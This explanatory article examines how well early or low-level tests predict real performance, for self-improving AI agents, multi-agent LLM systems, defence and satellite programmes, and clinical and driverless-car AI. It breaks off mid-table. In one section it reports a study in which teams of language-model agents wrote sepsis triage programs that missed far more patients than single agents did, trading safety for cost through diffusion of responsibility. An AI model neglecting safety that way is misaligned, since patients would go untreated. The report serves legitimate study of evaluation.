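Repeated tests of one copy of a system don't show how much quality varies when engineers rebuild or retrain it. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, stored skills or software. Each run produces a different agent, so the variance of a measured score is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance in true quality between the agents a method produces and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in testing one of them. More tests of the same agent reduce only the effect of $\sigma^2$.

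In nine papers on these methods, the typical lead over the strongest competitor was 3.4 points, and none of the papers estimated the variance of its results. Zeng and colleagues calculated that detecting such a lead reliably would take between 5 and 23 complete runs of each method, depending on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, one run per method would identify the best of four methods only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A programme that retrains its classifier once and sees a three-point gain has similarly weak evidence that the new classifier is better.

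### Shares and causes

A share of variance shows how far differences in a component go together with differences in outcome, so a component can be essential to mission success and still have a share of zero. If every satellite carries the same battery, for example, the battery explains none of the variance in outcomes, even though every mission would fail without it.

A factor can also account for a share of the differences in outcome without causing them. If commanders send trained crews out only in calm weather, the crews' share will include the effect of the weather. If they save trained crews for storms, training may look useless. Randomly assigning crews to missions removes this problem.

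An engineer deciding whether to install a new algorithm needs to know its effect with each crew and which crew will use it. The algorithm's share of the variance does not show this, even after random assignment. In the example with four configurations, the algorithm and the crew each account for a third of the variance between configurations, but installing the new algorithm gains 30 points with a trained crew and nothing with an untrained one.

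### Tracing one failure

In fault injection, testers plant an error in one component and observe whether it spreads. This can show how much the error raises the chance of mission failure, but testers also need operational records of how often the error occurs to estimate its effect on the overall failure rate. Suppose that missions fail 10% of the time normally and 40% of the time when testers put a false ship position into the message between two satellites. If that error occurs in only 5% of real missions, it adds 1.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A milder fault that adds 5 points to the chance of failure but occurs in 60% of missions adds 3 points.

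In a replay, testers return the system to an earlier point in an actual run, change one thing, and let the rest of the mission run again. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) works out when this gives a valid answer for teams of language-model agents. Everything that affects the later steps must either be in the record, so that testers can restore it, or be random in a way they can reproduce by drawing again. If something relevant is missing from the record, such as the state of an outside website or the position of a real ship, testers may be comparing two different situations.

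Replaying the same change can give different outcomes, so one replay is not enough. Chen and colleagues tested a team in which one agent planned the solution to a problem and another carried it out. They replaced the planner's message with alternatives and ran the rest of the task four times with each. The resulting ranking of the messages had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 runs per message, close to the 0.73 between two separate 16-run rankings. A model trained to predict each message's value from the same data was much less accurate, with a correlation of only 0.29.

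Removing an agent altogether tests something different, because the other agents then receive input they would never normally see, such as an empty message, and may fail for that reason. More runs don't correct this, since every run includes the same abnormal input.

When a rerun is impossible, investigators have only the record. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, adapt a method from manufacturing, where an error at one station of a production line carries over to later ones. They divide a run into stages and represent the state after stage $k$ as

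$$s_k = M_k s_{k-1} + a_k + d_k + e_k$$

where $s_k$ is a list of numbers describing how the work so far varies in ways that matter to the task. The matrix $M_k$ determines how much of the earlier variation carries over, $a_k$ is the effect of new information, $d_k$ is an abnormal disturbance that enters at this stage, and $e_k$ is ordinary noise. Investigators cannot see $s_k$ directly, so a second equation connects it to measurements that they construct from each stage's output and allows for measurement error.

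In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a team of agents has to find which two Southeast Asian capitals are furthest apart, and the agent searching the web returns a wrong pair. In the example's illustrative numbers, this error creates a deviation of 1 in retrieval and 0.3 in reasoning. After the next stage, the retrieval deviation is 0.9 and the reasoning deviation has grown to $0.3 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.45$, although the reasoning agent has added no error of its own. An evaluator who scores each stage alone might blame that agent.

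To locate the source, the method fits the equations to normal runs and predicts what each stage should have produced. It then compares the deviations from these predictions with the pattern that a disturbance at each stage would cause. For example, an error at the reasoning stage cannot explain an abnormal result at the earlier retrieval stage.

Attribution is harder with real records than in the example. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier methods that identified the faulty step in at most 43% of failed runs on a standard benchmark. Zhang and colleagues' own equations add effects together, so they are poorly suited to failures where every stage looks normal and only the combination is wrong. The result is also inferred from a pattern, so investigators should check it with a replay where possible.

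### Who gets the credit for an interaction

Replay results are hard to interpret when causes combine. Suppose the network can find small ships in clear weather and large ships under cloud, but a mission failed because it missed a small ship under cloud. Changing either the ship's size or the weather would have saved the mission, so each looks responsible for the whole failure. If instead two faults were each enough to cause the failure, repairing only one would not have saved the mission, so neither looks responsible.

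The example with four configurations raises the same problem. Using the new algorithm and a trained crew together raises success from 60% to 90%. If the algorithm is changed first, it adds nothing, and training the crew then adds 30 percentage points. In the opposite order, the algorithm adds all 30. Splitting the variance by level also depends on order here. The first factor entered gets a third of the variance between configurations, and the second gets two thirds because its share includes the interaction.

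The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, averages a factor's contribution over every possible order. It gives the algorithm and the crew 15 points each. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- The credits add up to the total effect.
- Factors that contribute in the same way get equal credit.
- A factor that never changes the result gets none.
- If the outcome is the sum of two measures, a factor's credit is the sum of its credits for each.

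These conditions are reasonable, but they are conventions. The success rates alone don't determine that the 30 points should be split equally. The split can also mislead a manager who is deciding whether to train the crew. Training adds 30 points with the new algorithm and nothing with the old one, but its Shapley value is 15 points in both cases.

Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires a result for every combination of factors, so 20 components require results for over a million configurations. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Aumann–Shapley value, a variant for very large populations. This method increases all members' contributions together from zero to full size, rather than adding members one at a time, and adds up the effect of each member's increase along the way.

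The researchers applied it to 1.67 million users of the social network Bluesky over two weeks in April 2026, as a stand-in for large simulations with AI agents. They measured a topic's popularity with a formula that combined users' numbers of followers, posts and replies. For one topic, the 10% of users with the most followers received 24% of the credit. In panels of 100 users they drew from the most visible accounts, as a small study might, the same group received 48%.

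Random panels did not exaggerate the influence of the most followed users, but they gave the top 1% only 0.8% of the credit instead of 3.7%. The paper proves that a single correction factor is guaranteed to make a small panel's results match those of the full population only if the outcome is a simple sum over the members. This suggests that credit assigned in an exercise with five drones may not carry over to a swarm of 500.

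The paper states that these shares are not causal claims. The researchers chose the formula that defined the outcome, and they did not test how the discussion would change if some users left.

### Failures that arise from the team

Assigning credit is hardest when every component works as intended and the failure comes from how people or agents divide the work. Richard and colleagues point out that introducing AI agents changes who decides what and who knows what among the staff, so the human team's performance can change along with the technology.

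Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied such failures by giving the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below \$1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and saving money.

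With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams' programs caught sepsis 59 percentage points less often than single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The teams' programs cost less to follow because following them meant treating fewer patients.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it was missing sick patients, and try to fix the problem once they had noticed it. Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams' programs did. Among runs that were alike in these three behaviours, the difference was 4 points, so the behaviours statistically account for 84% of the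 gap.

The 84% figure has the same weaknesses as any other share. Nobody assigned the behaviours at random, so something else about a run could have influenced both the behaviour and the result. The language model that identified the behaviours from the records had also been given information on how well each program performed, which may have affected which behaviours it identified.

The experiments with different team structures are better evidence of a cause, because the researchers changed the organisation and kept the model the same. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points, enough to match single agents. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions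 to look for safety problems.

Neither the single-agent results nor the size of the gap between team and single agent on one job predicted how well a team would do on another. In a second job, the agents built a program to recommend news articles while limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis job but the smallest on this one, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. The teams again showed diffusion of responsibility, but it consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

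## Records of defence and space programmes

Military and space agencies test systems for years before relying on them, so their records show what happened when systems went from early tests to realistic use. Few of these systems contained modern AI. The most detailed records cover armoured vehicles from 2003 and satellites launched between 1983 and 1997, and the Pentagon's latest summary of test results doesn't separate AI-enabled systems from the rest. The records are still a useful comparison because engineers understand engines and radios much better than trained networks. If early tests are poor predictors even for engines and radios, testers have little reason to expect them to be better for AI.

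### How many systems fall short

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), judges whether major systems work in realistic conditions. The table shows how many met their reliability requirements in operational testing. The figures up to 2011 come from the National Research Council, and the last row from DOT&E's *FY 2016 Annual Report* (2016).

| Period | Tests or systems counted | Met the requirement |
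|---|---|---|
| 1985–1990 | Tests of the largest programmes | 41% |
| 1996–2000 | Tests of the largest programmes | 20% |
| 1997–2006 | Tests of the largest Army programmes | About a third |
| 2006–2011 | 52 system evaluations | 50% |
| Fiscal 2011 | 15 systems | 40% |
| Fiscal 2016 | 26 systems | 42% |

Missing data make the 2016 figure look worse than it is. Four of the 26 systems failed outright, and another four met the requirements for some of their parts. The test office could not assess seven more because they had too little test data or no reliability requirement.

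The National Research Council also reports that 30% of 170 systems since 1985 had failed to demonstrate their required reliability, a much more favourable figure. The Council doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a system can fail one test and pass the next.

More recent figures use two broader judgements. A system is effective if it can accomplish its missions, and suitable if it is reliable, available, safe and maintainable enough for service. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), four of 11 systems were effective in fiscal 2025, compared with 89 of 167 over the previous nine years. Three of 13 were suitable, compared with 77 of 159. The drop in suitability may be chance, since at the earlier rate three or fewer of 13 systems would be suitable about 6% of the time.

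These shares show that systems often fail realistic tests, but they do not show whether earlier tests predicted those failures. A failed test also seldom ended a programme. The Pentagon cancelled none of the 52 systems evaluated between 2006 and 2011.

### Requirements that leave out the mission

Some systems can pass every early test because the requirements don't mention their main job. The P-8A is a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines. Its key requirements covered reliability, self-protection, radios, and carrying weapons and sonar buoys over a given distance. DOT&E's *FY 2013 Annual Report* (2014) points out that a contractor could have met all of them with an aircraft that couldn't find or sink a submarine.

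According to DOT&E, many of the sensors in an Army battlefield programme met their requirements but were of no use to soldiers. Some only had to produce pictures in which a human face was recognisable at a given distance. In realistic tests, enemy soldiers could easily spot the large antennas that sent the pictures back. The Army cancelled parts of the programme.

The Virginia-class submarine is an example of a false alarm. It missed two key requirements, but the test office judged it effective and suitable because it performed at least as well as the older Los Angeles class in every mission area.

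Operators can also limit how well a system performs. Soldiers found the Army's WIN-T communications network difficult to use even when its hardware and software were working properly. After a failure, restarting it could take 40 minutes to an hour. A test of the equipment alone would not have shown how much this slowed a unit down.

### The drop from developmental to operational results

The National Research Council presents a comparison of 44 large Army systems from 1995 to 2004 that had reliability results from both developmental and operational testing, on the same measure and fairly close together in time. The council suggests four reasons why the developmental results are often too high. Developmental tests use highly trained operators, sometimes called "golden crews". These operators often know the sequence of events in advance. The tests often leave out the enemy. Some of the system's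 functions are only simulated, which may be why faults in the connections between parts often first appear in operational tests.

Test conditions can have a large effect on which parts fail. The gun turret on one vehicle caused 8% of the failures in the developmental test and 60% in the operational test. In the developmental test, contractor technicians operated the vehicle while it stood still and ran on external power. In the operational test, soldiers drove it around on its own power.

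Testers can correct for part of this by reweighting. If 10% of test driving but 80% of mission driving is over rough ground, they can give the rough-ground results more weight. For the turret vehicle, reweighting the developmental results to match the planned missions raised the turret's share of failures from 8% to 24%. This raised the number of turret failures per 100 other failures from nine to 31, but the operational test had 153. Reweighting therefore didn't account for most of the difference.

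Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues, in *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, put the typical drop in reliability for vehicles at 20% to 50%. A vehicle that must average 1,000 miles between serious failures would have to average 1,250 to 2,000 miles in developmental testing. If the risk of failure is the same for every mile, cutting the average from 1,000 to 500 miles lowers the chance of completing a 200-mile mission without a serious failure from 82% to 67%.

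A higher reliability target in a developmental test helps only if the test can trigger the kinds of failure that occur in the field. Paul Ellner, an Army reliability specialist, told the council that even 100% reliability in a developmental test could be meaningless if the faults that matter appear only in the field.

DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* covers 115 programmes that ran at least six months late and gives the number in which testing revealed performance problems that contributed to the delay.

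| Developmental testing | Problem in operational testing | No problem in operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 32 | 38 |
| No problem | 17 | 28 |

Problems occurred in operational testing for 46% of the programmes that had a problem in developmental testing and 38% of those that did not. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, so developmental test results were almost useless as a warning of operational problems within this group.

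However, the test office studied only delayed programmes, so programmes that passed both stages smoothly are mostly missing. If another 100 such programmes were added, the 38% would fall to 12%, and developmental problems would look like a good warning. Engineers also had time to repair the faults they found in developmental testing, which makes the early result look less predictive than it was.

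### Combining tests of the Stryker vehicle

The Stryker is a family of US Army armoured vehicles that share a chassis but carry different equipment. Laura Freeman, who later co-wrote the 2021 proposal on low-level tests and mission success, worked with Dickinson and colleagues on data from the vehicles' developmental and operational tests in 2003. They counted system aborts, which are failures that leave a vehicle unable to start or continue its mission. The vehicles were required to average 1,000 miles between aborts.

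The developmental tests covered 192,793 miles with 131 aborts, or one every 1,472 miles. The operational tests covered 66,749 miles with 68 aborts, or one every 982 miles, a drop of a third. But some variants had only one or two aborts in the operational tests, so their separate results were very uncertain. The researchers therefore combined both stages and all the variants in one model:

$$\begin{aligned}
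T_{\text{dev}} &\sim \text{Weibull}(\eta_j, \beta) \\
T_{\text{op}} &\sim \text{Weibull}(\delta\,\eta_j, \beta) \\
\eta_j &\sim \text{Gamma}(a, b)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $T$ is the distance between aborts, and $\sim$ means "follows this distribution". The value $\eta_j$ sets how far variant $j$ typically travels between aborts in developmental testing. The factor $\delta$ converts this distance to operational conditions and is the same for every variant. The value $\beta$ determines whether the risk of an abort rises or falls with the distance since the last one.

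The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values and uses the data to narrow that range. It is hierarchical because the variants' values come from a common distribution, which the model also estimates. The estimate for a variant with few data therefore depends partly on data from the others.

The table gives average miles between aborts, with 95% intervals for operational conditions.

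| Variant | Developmental average | Operational average | Operational aborts | Interval, operational data only | Interval, combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry carrier | 1,580 | 857 | 35 | 616–1,230 | 864–1,960 |
| Anti-tank | 1,770 | 861 | 12 | 493–1,667 | 870–2,649 |
| Engineer | 717 | 290 | 13 | 170–545 | 344–1,043 |
| Mortar carrier | 529 | 1,130 | 4 | 441–4,148 | 504–2,412 |
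| Reconnaissance | 2,158 | 2,687 | 2 | 743–22,187 | 1,038–4,185 |
| Fire support | 2,217 | 2,306 | 1 | 414–91,082 | 994–4,247 |
| Commander's | 2,196 | 8,494 | 1 | 1,525–335,495 | 1,291–5,346 |
| Medical | Not tested | No aborts | 0 | At least 657 | 751–7,245 |

Developmental results ranked the variants fairly well. Across the seven variants that went through both stages, the rank correlation between the two averages is 0.68, which would arise by chance 5% to 6% of the time. The results were less useful for deciding which variants met the 1,000-mile requirement. Five variants averaged more than 1,000 miles in developmental testing, but two of them fell below that in operational testing. The mortar carrier averaged less than 1,000 miles in developmental testing and more in operational testing, though it had only four aborts in the operational test.

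The combined model made the estimates much more precise for variants with few aborts. The operational data alone gave an estimate of 8,494 miles between aborts for the commander's vehicle, although none of the six vehicles had gone further than about 2,000. The combined model lowered this to 2,664 miles and greatly narrowed the interval. It also gave an estimate of 2,529 miles for the medical vehicle, which had no aborts and no developmental test.

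For the infantry carrier, which had the most data, the interval widened and the estimate rose from 857 to 1,302 miles. The anti-tank vehicle's estimate rose from 861 to 1,541 miles. Both estimates moved from below the requirement to above it, partly because the vehicles had done better in developmental testing and partly because the two analyses treated the risk of an abort differently. The analysis of operational data alone assumed that the risk was constant. In the combined model, the estimated risk fell with distance since the last abort, which implies more very long runs and a higher average.

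The gain in precision depends mainly on the assumption that every variant's reliability changes by the same factor in operational use. The model's estimate of this factor was 0.83, a drop of 17%, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.26. But in the raw data, reliability fell by 46% to 60% for the three variants with at least 12 operational aborts and rose for the other four. If one factor applied to all seven and the risk per mile were constant, differences this large would arise only about 6% of the time. Fitting a single factor with a constant risk also gives a drop of about 37% instead of 17%, so the size of the average drop depends on the model too.

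For example, if mine-clearing equipment broke down only in realistic use, the breakdowns would affect the engineer vehicle alone. The model would spread some of that effect over all the variants and so overestimate the engineer vehicle's reliability.

*Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, a later account by Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, uses a version in which operational reliability can't be higher than developmental reliability. It also applies a similar method to an invented family of four vehicles, which are tested in three rounds with repairs in between. The model's estimates showed all four becoming more reliable, whereas separate analyses of each round showed this for only two. But the model assumes that repairs always help, so its result is poor evidence that they did.

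Dickinson and colleagues describe their estimates as more accurate but did not compare them with the vehicles' later record in service. The National Research Council says such comparisons are the only way to find out whether this kind of model works when the tests, missions and design all change.

### Warnings about unready systems

Early results can also lead officials to cancel the test that would have checked them. In 2014 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, predicted that an operational test of an early version of the F-35 fighter would only confirm that the aircraft had limited military use. DOT&E reported that the programme's leaders agreed and cancelled the test. The forecast may have been right, but there was no test result to compare it with.

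The Army held a trial of its Integrated Air and Missile Defense system with soldiers despite a similar warning. The test office had advised against the trial because the system was immature and fell well short of its requirements. The trial confirmed that the system's effectiveness, suitability and survivability were poor. This supports the claim that such warnings predict poor results, but it is only one case, and the same office made the forecast and judged the outcome.

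A dispute over an unmanned minehunting vehicle shows that people also have to interpret early results correctly. The Remote Multi-Mission Vehicle, which towed a sonar, had to average 75 hours between mission failures. After tests in 2013, the test office estimated 31 hours and found no evidence of improvement over earlier versions. For a ten-hour mission with a constant risk of failure, the estimated and required averages would mean success rates of 73% and 88%. Navy officials told Congress that the tests had shown reliability well above the requirement. The test office attributes the Navy's higher figures to incorrect analysis. Reliability problems continued in later tests, and the Navy cancelled the programme in 2016.

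The same report contains a rare forecast that goes from one component to a mission. The aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford has an electromagnetic catapult for launching aircraft. The test office gave it a 67% chance of getting through a day of 160 flights without a critical failure, and less than 7% for a four-day surge with 270 flights a day. These figures match the product rule with one failure in every 400 launches:

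$$\left(\tfrac{399}{400}\right)^{160} \approx 0.67 \qquad \left(\tfrac{399}{400}\right)^{1080} \approx 0.07$$

The forecast was far worse for the system that catches landing aircraft, which had a less than 0.2% chance of running for a single day without interruption. Whether a failure would defeat the ship's mission depends on how quickly the crew could repair it and how many flights the mission could lose and still succeed.

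### Ground tests and failures in orbit

Satellite builders can rarely repair anything after launch, so they test complete satellites on the ground. In a thermal vacuum test, they put the satellite in an airless chamber and expose it to temperatures like those in space. Wright and Arnheim studied this test for the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government on space programmes. Their paper, *Insight into the Value of System Level Thermal Vacuum Testing*, uses records of 39 government satellites.

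The test sequence revealed an average of 4.1 serious faults per satellite, meaning faults that would have reduced the reliability of the mission, including the loss of a backup. Every satellite had at least one, although all had been through earlier tests. The first satellites of a new design averaged 6.0, compared with 3.7 for later ones.

Wright and Arnheim judged that earlier tests should have caught 44% of the faults, including broken wires, bent connector pins and wrongly installed parts. Between 0.8 and 1.7 faults per satellite appeared only under the combination of vacuum and temperature, so ordinary testing would not have revealed them. This is good evidence against the assurance claim for component tests.

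Running temperature cycles at normal air pressure beforehand seemed to reduce faults in the vacuum chamber. The 25 satellites that went through this extra test averaged 3.7 faults each in the chamber, while the other 14 averaged 4.8. Satellites were not assigned to the extra test at random, so the two groups may also have differed in design or build quality.

The thermal vacuum test missed faults too. Wright and Arnheim rate it as 72% effective. Ground crews found another 3.4 faults per satellite between the chamber test and shipment to the launch site, and earlier tests had missed 47% of those. Repairs that late are risky because crews often don't repeat the full test afterwards.

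These figures show that the test prevents failures, but not that its results predict them. Engineers repaired the faults they found, so a satellite with ten faults in the chamber might have been as reliable in orbit as one with two. The study compares the average number of faults at each stage and doesn't match each satellite's test results with its record in orbit.

Two other studies had similar findings. *The Effectiveness of Satellite Environmental Acceptance Tests* (2006) concludes that these tests appreciably reduce failures early in flight, and *Orbital Experience from an Integration and Test Perspective* (2005) reports that failures in orbit correlate with both environmental testing and hardware retesting. In the late 1990s, when builders were under pressure to save time and money, the share of US satellites with a serious failure in their first three years rose to nearly 30%. Wright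 and Arnheim cite this trend as a reason to be cautious about cutting tests, but it doesn't by itself show that less testing caused the failures.

The owner of a large constellation can tolerate losing a few satellites. The Aerospace Corporation's *Considerations for Proliferated Space Vehicle Qualification* (2026) suggests testing a design in orbit before mass production, then gradually reducing the ground tests if the first satellites succeed. This would produce the matched records that the older study lacks. It would also make the early satellites' success the main evidence that later ones will work, even though the later ones may carry different software.

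### What the records leave out

The most obvious gap in these records is the systems that never reached a realistic test. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon spent \$58 billion over two decades on programmes that it eventually cancelled. If low-level tests correctly identified some of those as hopeless, a comparison of systems that went through both stages leaves those warnings out. Repairs hide other correct warnings, because a fault that is found and fixed no longer causes a failure later, as happened with the satellites.

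Operational tests also only approximate missions. They are short and use few vehicles or aircraft, so they reveal little about wear and ageing. Over three years, 13% of reliability requirements had planned tests shorter than the requirement, such as a 50-hour test of a system that must average 100 hours between failures. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged only 16 of 26 test programmes fully adequate. The reasons for the shortfalls included unrealistic conditions, poor simulations, and differences between the tested and fielded versions.

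Combat records can be just as selective. The Navy argued that a missile kit for its KC-130J aircraft needed little further testing because crews had used it successfully in war since 2010. The test office found plenty of data about daytime attacks on stationary targets from one altitude, but very little about night attacks, moving targets or other altitudes. A high success rate in service may therefore partly reflect the missions that commanders chose.

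Even these records are only partly public. The National Academies found that the Pentagon lacked archives of test data. The Pentagon's test office left previously public information out of one annual report but included such information again the next year, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023). The office later removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, and the watchdog group POGO published copies.

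Future records may cover fewer programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 90 of the 173 weapons programmes under the test office's oversight left its list after staff cuts in 2025. The reasons included cancellations, mergers and decisions that a programme no longer needed oversight. If the remaining programmes are the largest or most troubled ones, their failure rate will be a poor guide to the rate among the rest.

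## Records of AI systems in clinics, on roads and in software work

Hospitals, driverless-car companies and software projects have used modern AI widely enough to compare low-level scores with results in real use, which most of the military and space programmes have not. Some scores misled people because the tests measured the wrong thing, took place in the wrong conditions, or left out the people who use the system.

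### Retinal screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Google developed a program that detects this damage in photographs of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared such a program with human graders on 25,326 "gradable" images (those clear enough to judge) from Thailand's national screening programme.

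A clinic also has to deal with patients whose photographs are too dark or blurred to grade. Suppose 5% of 1,000 patients need a specialist and the program makes no mistakes on clear images. If 15% of the images are unusable and nurses refer all those patients, the specialists receive about 190 people instead of 50. The program's accuracy on gradable images does not account for these extra referrals.

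Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed the program in use and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. They found that social and environmental factors affected the program's performance and the nurses' work. The image test had not involved nurses, and it had used only images that met a standard that some clinic photographs would not meet.

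The early test nevertheless predicted the program's accuracy in real use fairly well. Between December 2018 and March 2020, the program gave immediate results and referral advice to patients in the Thai programme. It was right about sight-threatening disease for 94.7% of the 7,651 patients in the analysis. However, regional specialists checked every image as a precaution, and accuracy does not measure how many patients went to their appointments or kept their sight.

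### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells medical records software that includes a model for predicting sepsis. More than half of US hospitals use the software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

The Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing and substantially worse than Epic had reported. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

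One reason for the difference is that Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone are an imprecise definition of sepsis and not the one that matters to patients. A bill can show that a hospital treated someone for sepsis without showing when the illness began. A model can therefore predict billing codes well by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. Such a warning comes too late to help.

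The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, so a hospital with many such patients can't rely on a score from elsewhere. Both studies measured how well the model predicted sepsis, not whether its alarms saved lives, which also depends on how quickly staff respond.

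### Hard braking and crashes

Crashes are so rare that judging the safety of a local road may take years of data. Researchers therefore look for more frequent events that could stand in for crashes. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared police-reported crashes with hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto across about 100,000 stretches of road in California and 66,000 in Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many stretches as crashes did.

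Their model of the expected number of crashes has the form

$$\text{crashes} = \text{miles driven} \times e^{\,b_0 + b_1 \ln H + \dots}$$

where $H$ is the rate of hard braking and the remaining terms cover the type of road, the number of lanes, ramps and bends. The estimate of $b_1$ was 0.23 for Virginia and 0.02 for California. If the braking rate doubles, the expected crash rate therefore rises by 17% in Virginia and 1.4% in California (assuming that the researchers used natural logarithms).

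The California estimate is too small for hard braking to be much use as a proxy for crash risk. At one freeway merge near San Francisco, which Li and colleagues use as an example, there were more than 80 crashes in ten years, and drivers braked hard over 70 times as often as on the average California freeway. By the California estimate, 70 times as much hard braking goes with only 9% more crashes on otherwise similar roads. Li and colleagues call hard braking a reliable proxy because both estimates are statistically significant, but with 1.7 million crashes in the data, even a very weak relationship can be significant.

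The braking data come from recent months and the crash data from the previous several years, so the study also doesn't test whether braking predicts later crashes. At best, it shows that some lasting features of a road, such as a badly designed junction, cause both the braking and the crashes.

Hard braking can also help identify dangerous drivers. Virginia Tech's *Driver safety at forefront of VTTI research on hard-braking* (2021) describes a study with over a million hours of recorded driving. The researchers adjusted their definition of a risky event to suit their purpose, such as finding the most dangerous 1% of drivers.

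Neither study validates hard braking as a way to judge changes to a driverless car. A developer could reduce the number of hard-braking events by limiting how sharply the car brakes, but the car would then hit people it could otherwise have avoided. This would be a surrogate paradox like the one with the heart drugs.

### Disengagements

For years California required companies testing driverless cars to report disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over or the system switches itself off. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the lowest rate for any company in 2019 was 76 per million miles. Simulations by Google and Waymo suggested that about one in five manual disengagements would otherwise have ended in a collision. If that were true of all 76, they would have prevented about 15 collisions per million miles, about three times the US human rate of about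 4.7 crashes per million miles. But the one-in-five figure may not hold for other companies, or when the system switches itself off.

The number of disengagements also depends heavily on the people in the car. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examined 41 disengagements that occurred in crashes. Operators had taken over as a precaution in 19 of them and in reaction to reckless road users in 16, while the other six had other causes. A company could improve its figures by telling operators to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. It could also drive mainly on highways, where disengagements are less common than on crowded streets.

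Disengagements therefore measured the wrong thing, and companies had complained about this by 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020). California replaced the disengagement reports in April 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says that companies and others wanted to avoid reporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists the new measures, which include system failures, cars that get stuck, and hard braking. For the reason above, the hard braking figures could also mislead if regulators use them to compare companies whose cars brake differently.

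### Estimating crashes from near misses

Traffic engineers sometimes estimate the number of crashes from near misses alone. They measure the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to fit a curve to the shortest times observed and extend it to zero, the point at which a crash occurs.

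*Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes two ways to select the extremes. Engineers can divide the recording into equal periods and keep the closest call in each. Or they can keep every conflict closer than some threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, which is the approach that *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) takes. With the usual curve for the threshold method, the chance that a conflict is a crash is

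$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{conflict}) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $u$ is the threshold, $\sigma$ describes how far the times spread below it, and $\xi$ sets the shape of the curve's tail. Multiplying this chance by the number of conflicts gives the crash forecast.

The forecast is very sensitive to the tail. The table uses a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a $\sigma$ of 0.4 seconds.

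| Tail shape $\xi$ | Forecast crashes per 1,000 conflicts |
|---|---|
| 0 (the limit of the formula) | 24 |
| -0.1 | 9 |
| -0.2 | 1 |
| -0.3 | 0 |

The value of $\xi$ depends mostly on the closest calls, which are scarce, so an engineer with a few weeks of video may be unable to tell these four curves apart.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction* cites earlier studies in which such methods predicted crashes more accurately than regression models did. These more accurate forecasts can still be too inaccurate to show that a car is safe. The paper applies the method to simulated traffic, so the accuracy of its forecasts also depends on whether simulated drivers have near misses as often as real ones.

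The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. Li and colleagues cite two proposed conditions for using near misses in place of crashes: the two should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. A driver who falls asleep may crash without the last-second swerve that turns other conflicts into near misses, in which case near misses would be a poor guide to that kind of crash.

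### Waymo's safety record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas. That is far enough to compare the rates of most kinds of crash directly with those of human drivers. Waymo makes this comparison per million miles, using human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
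| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
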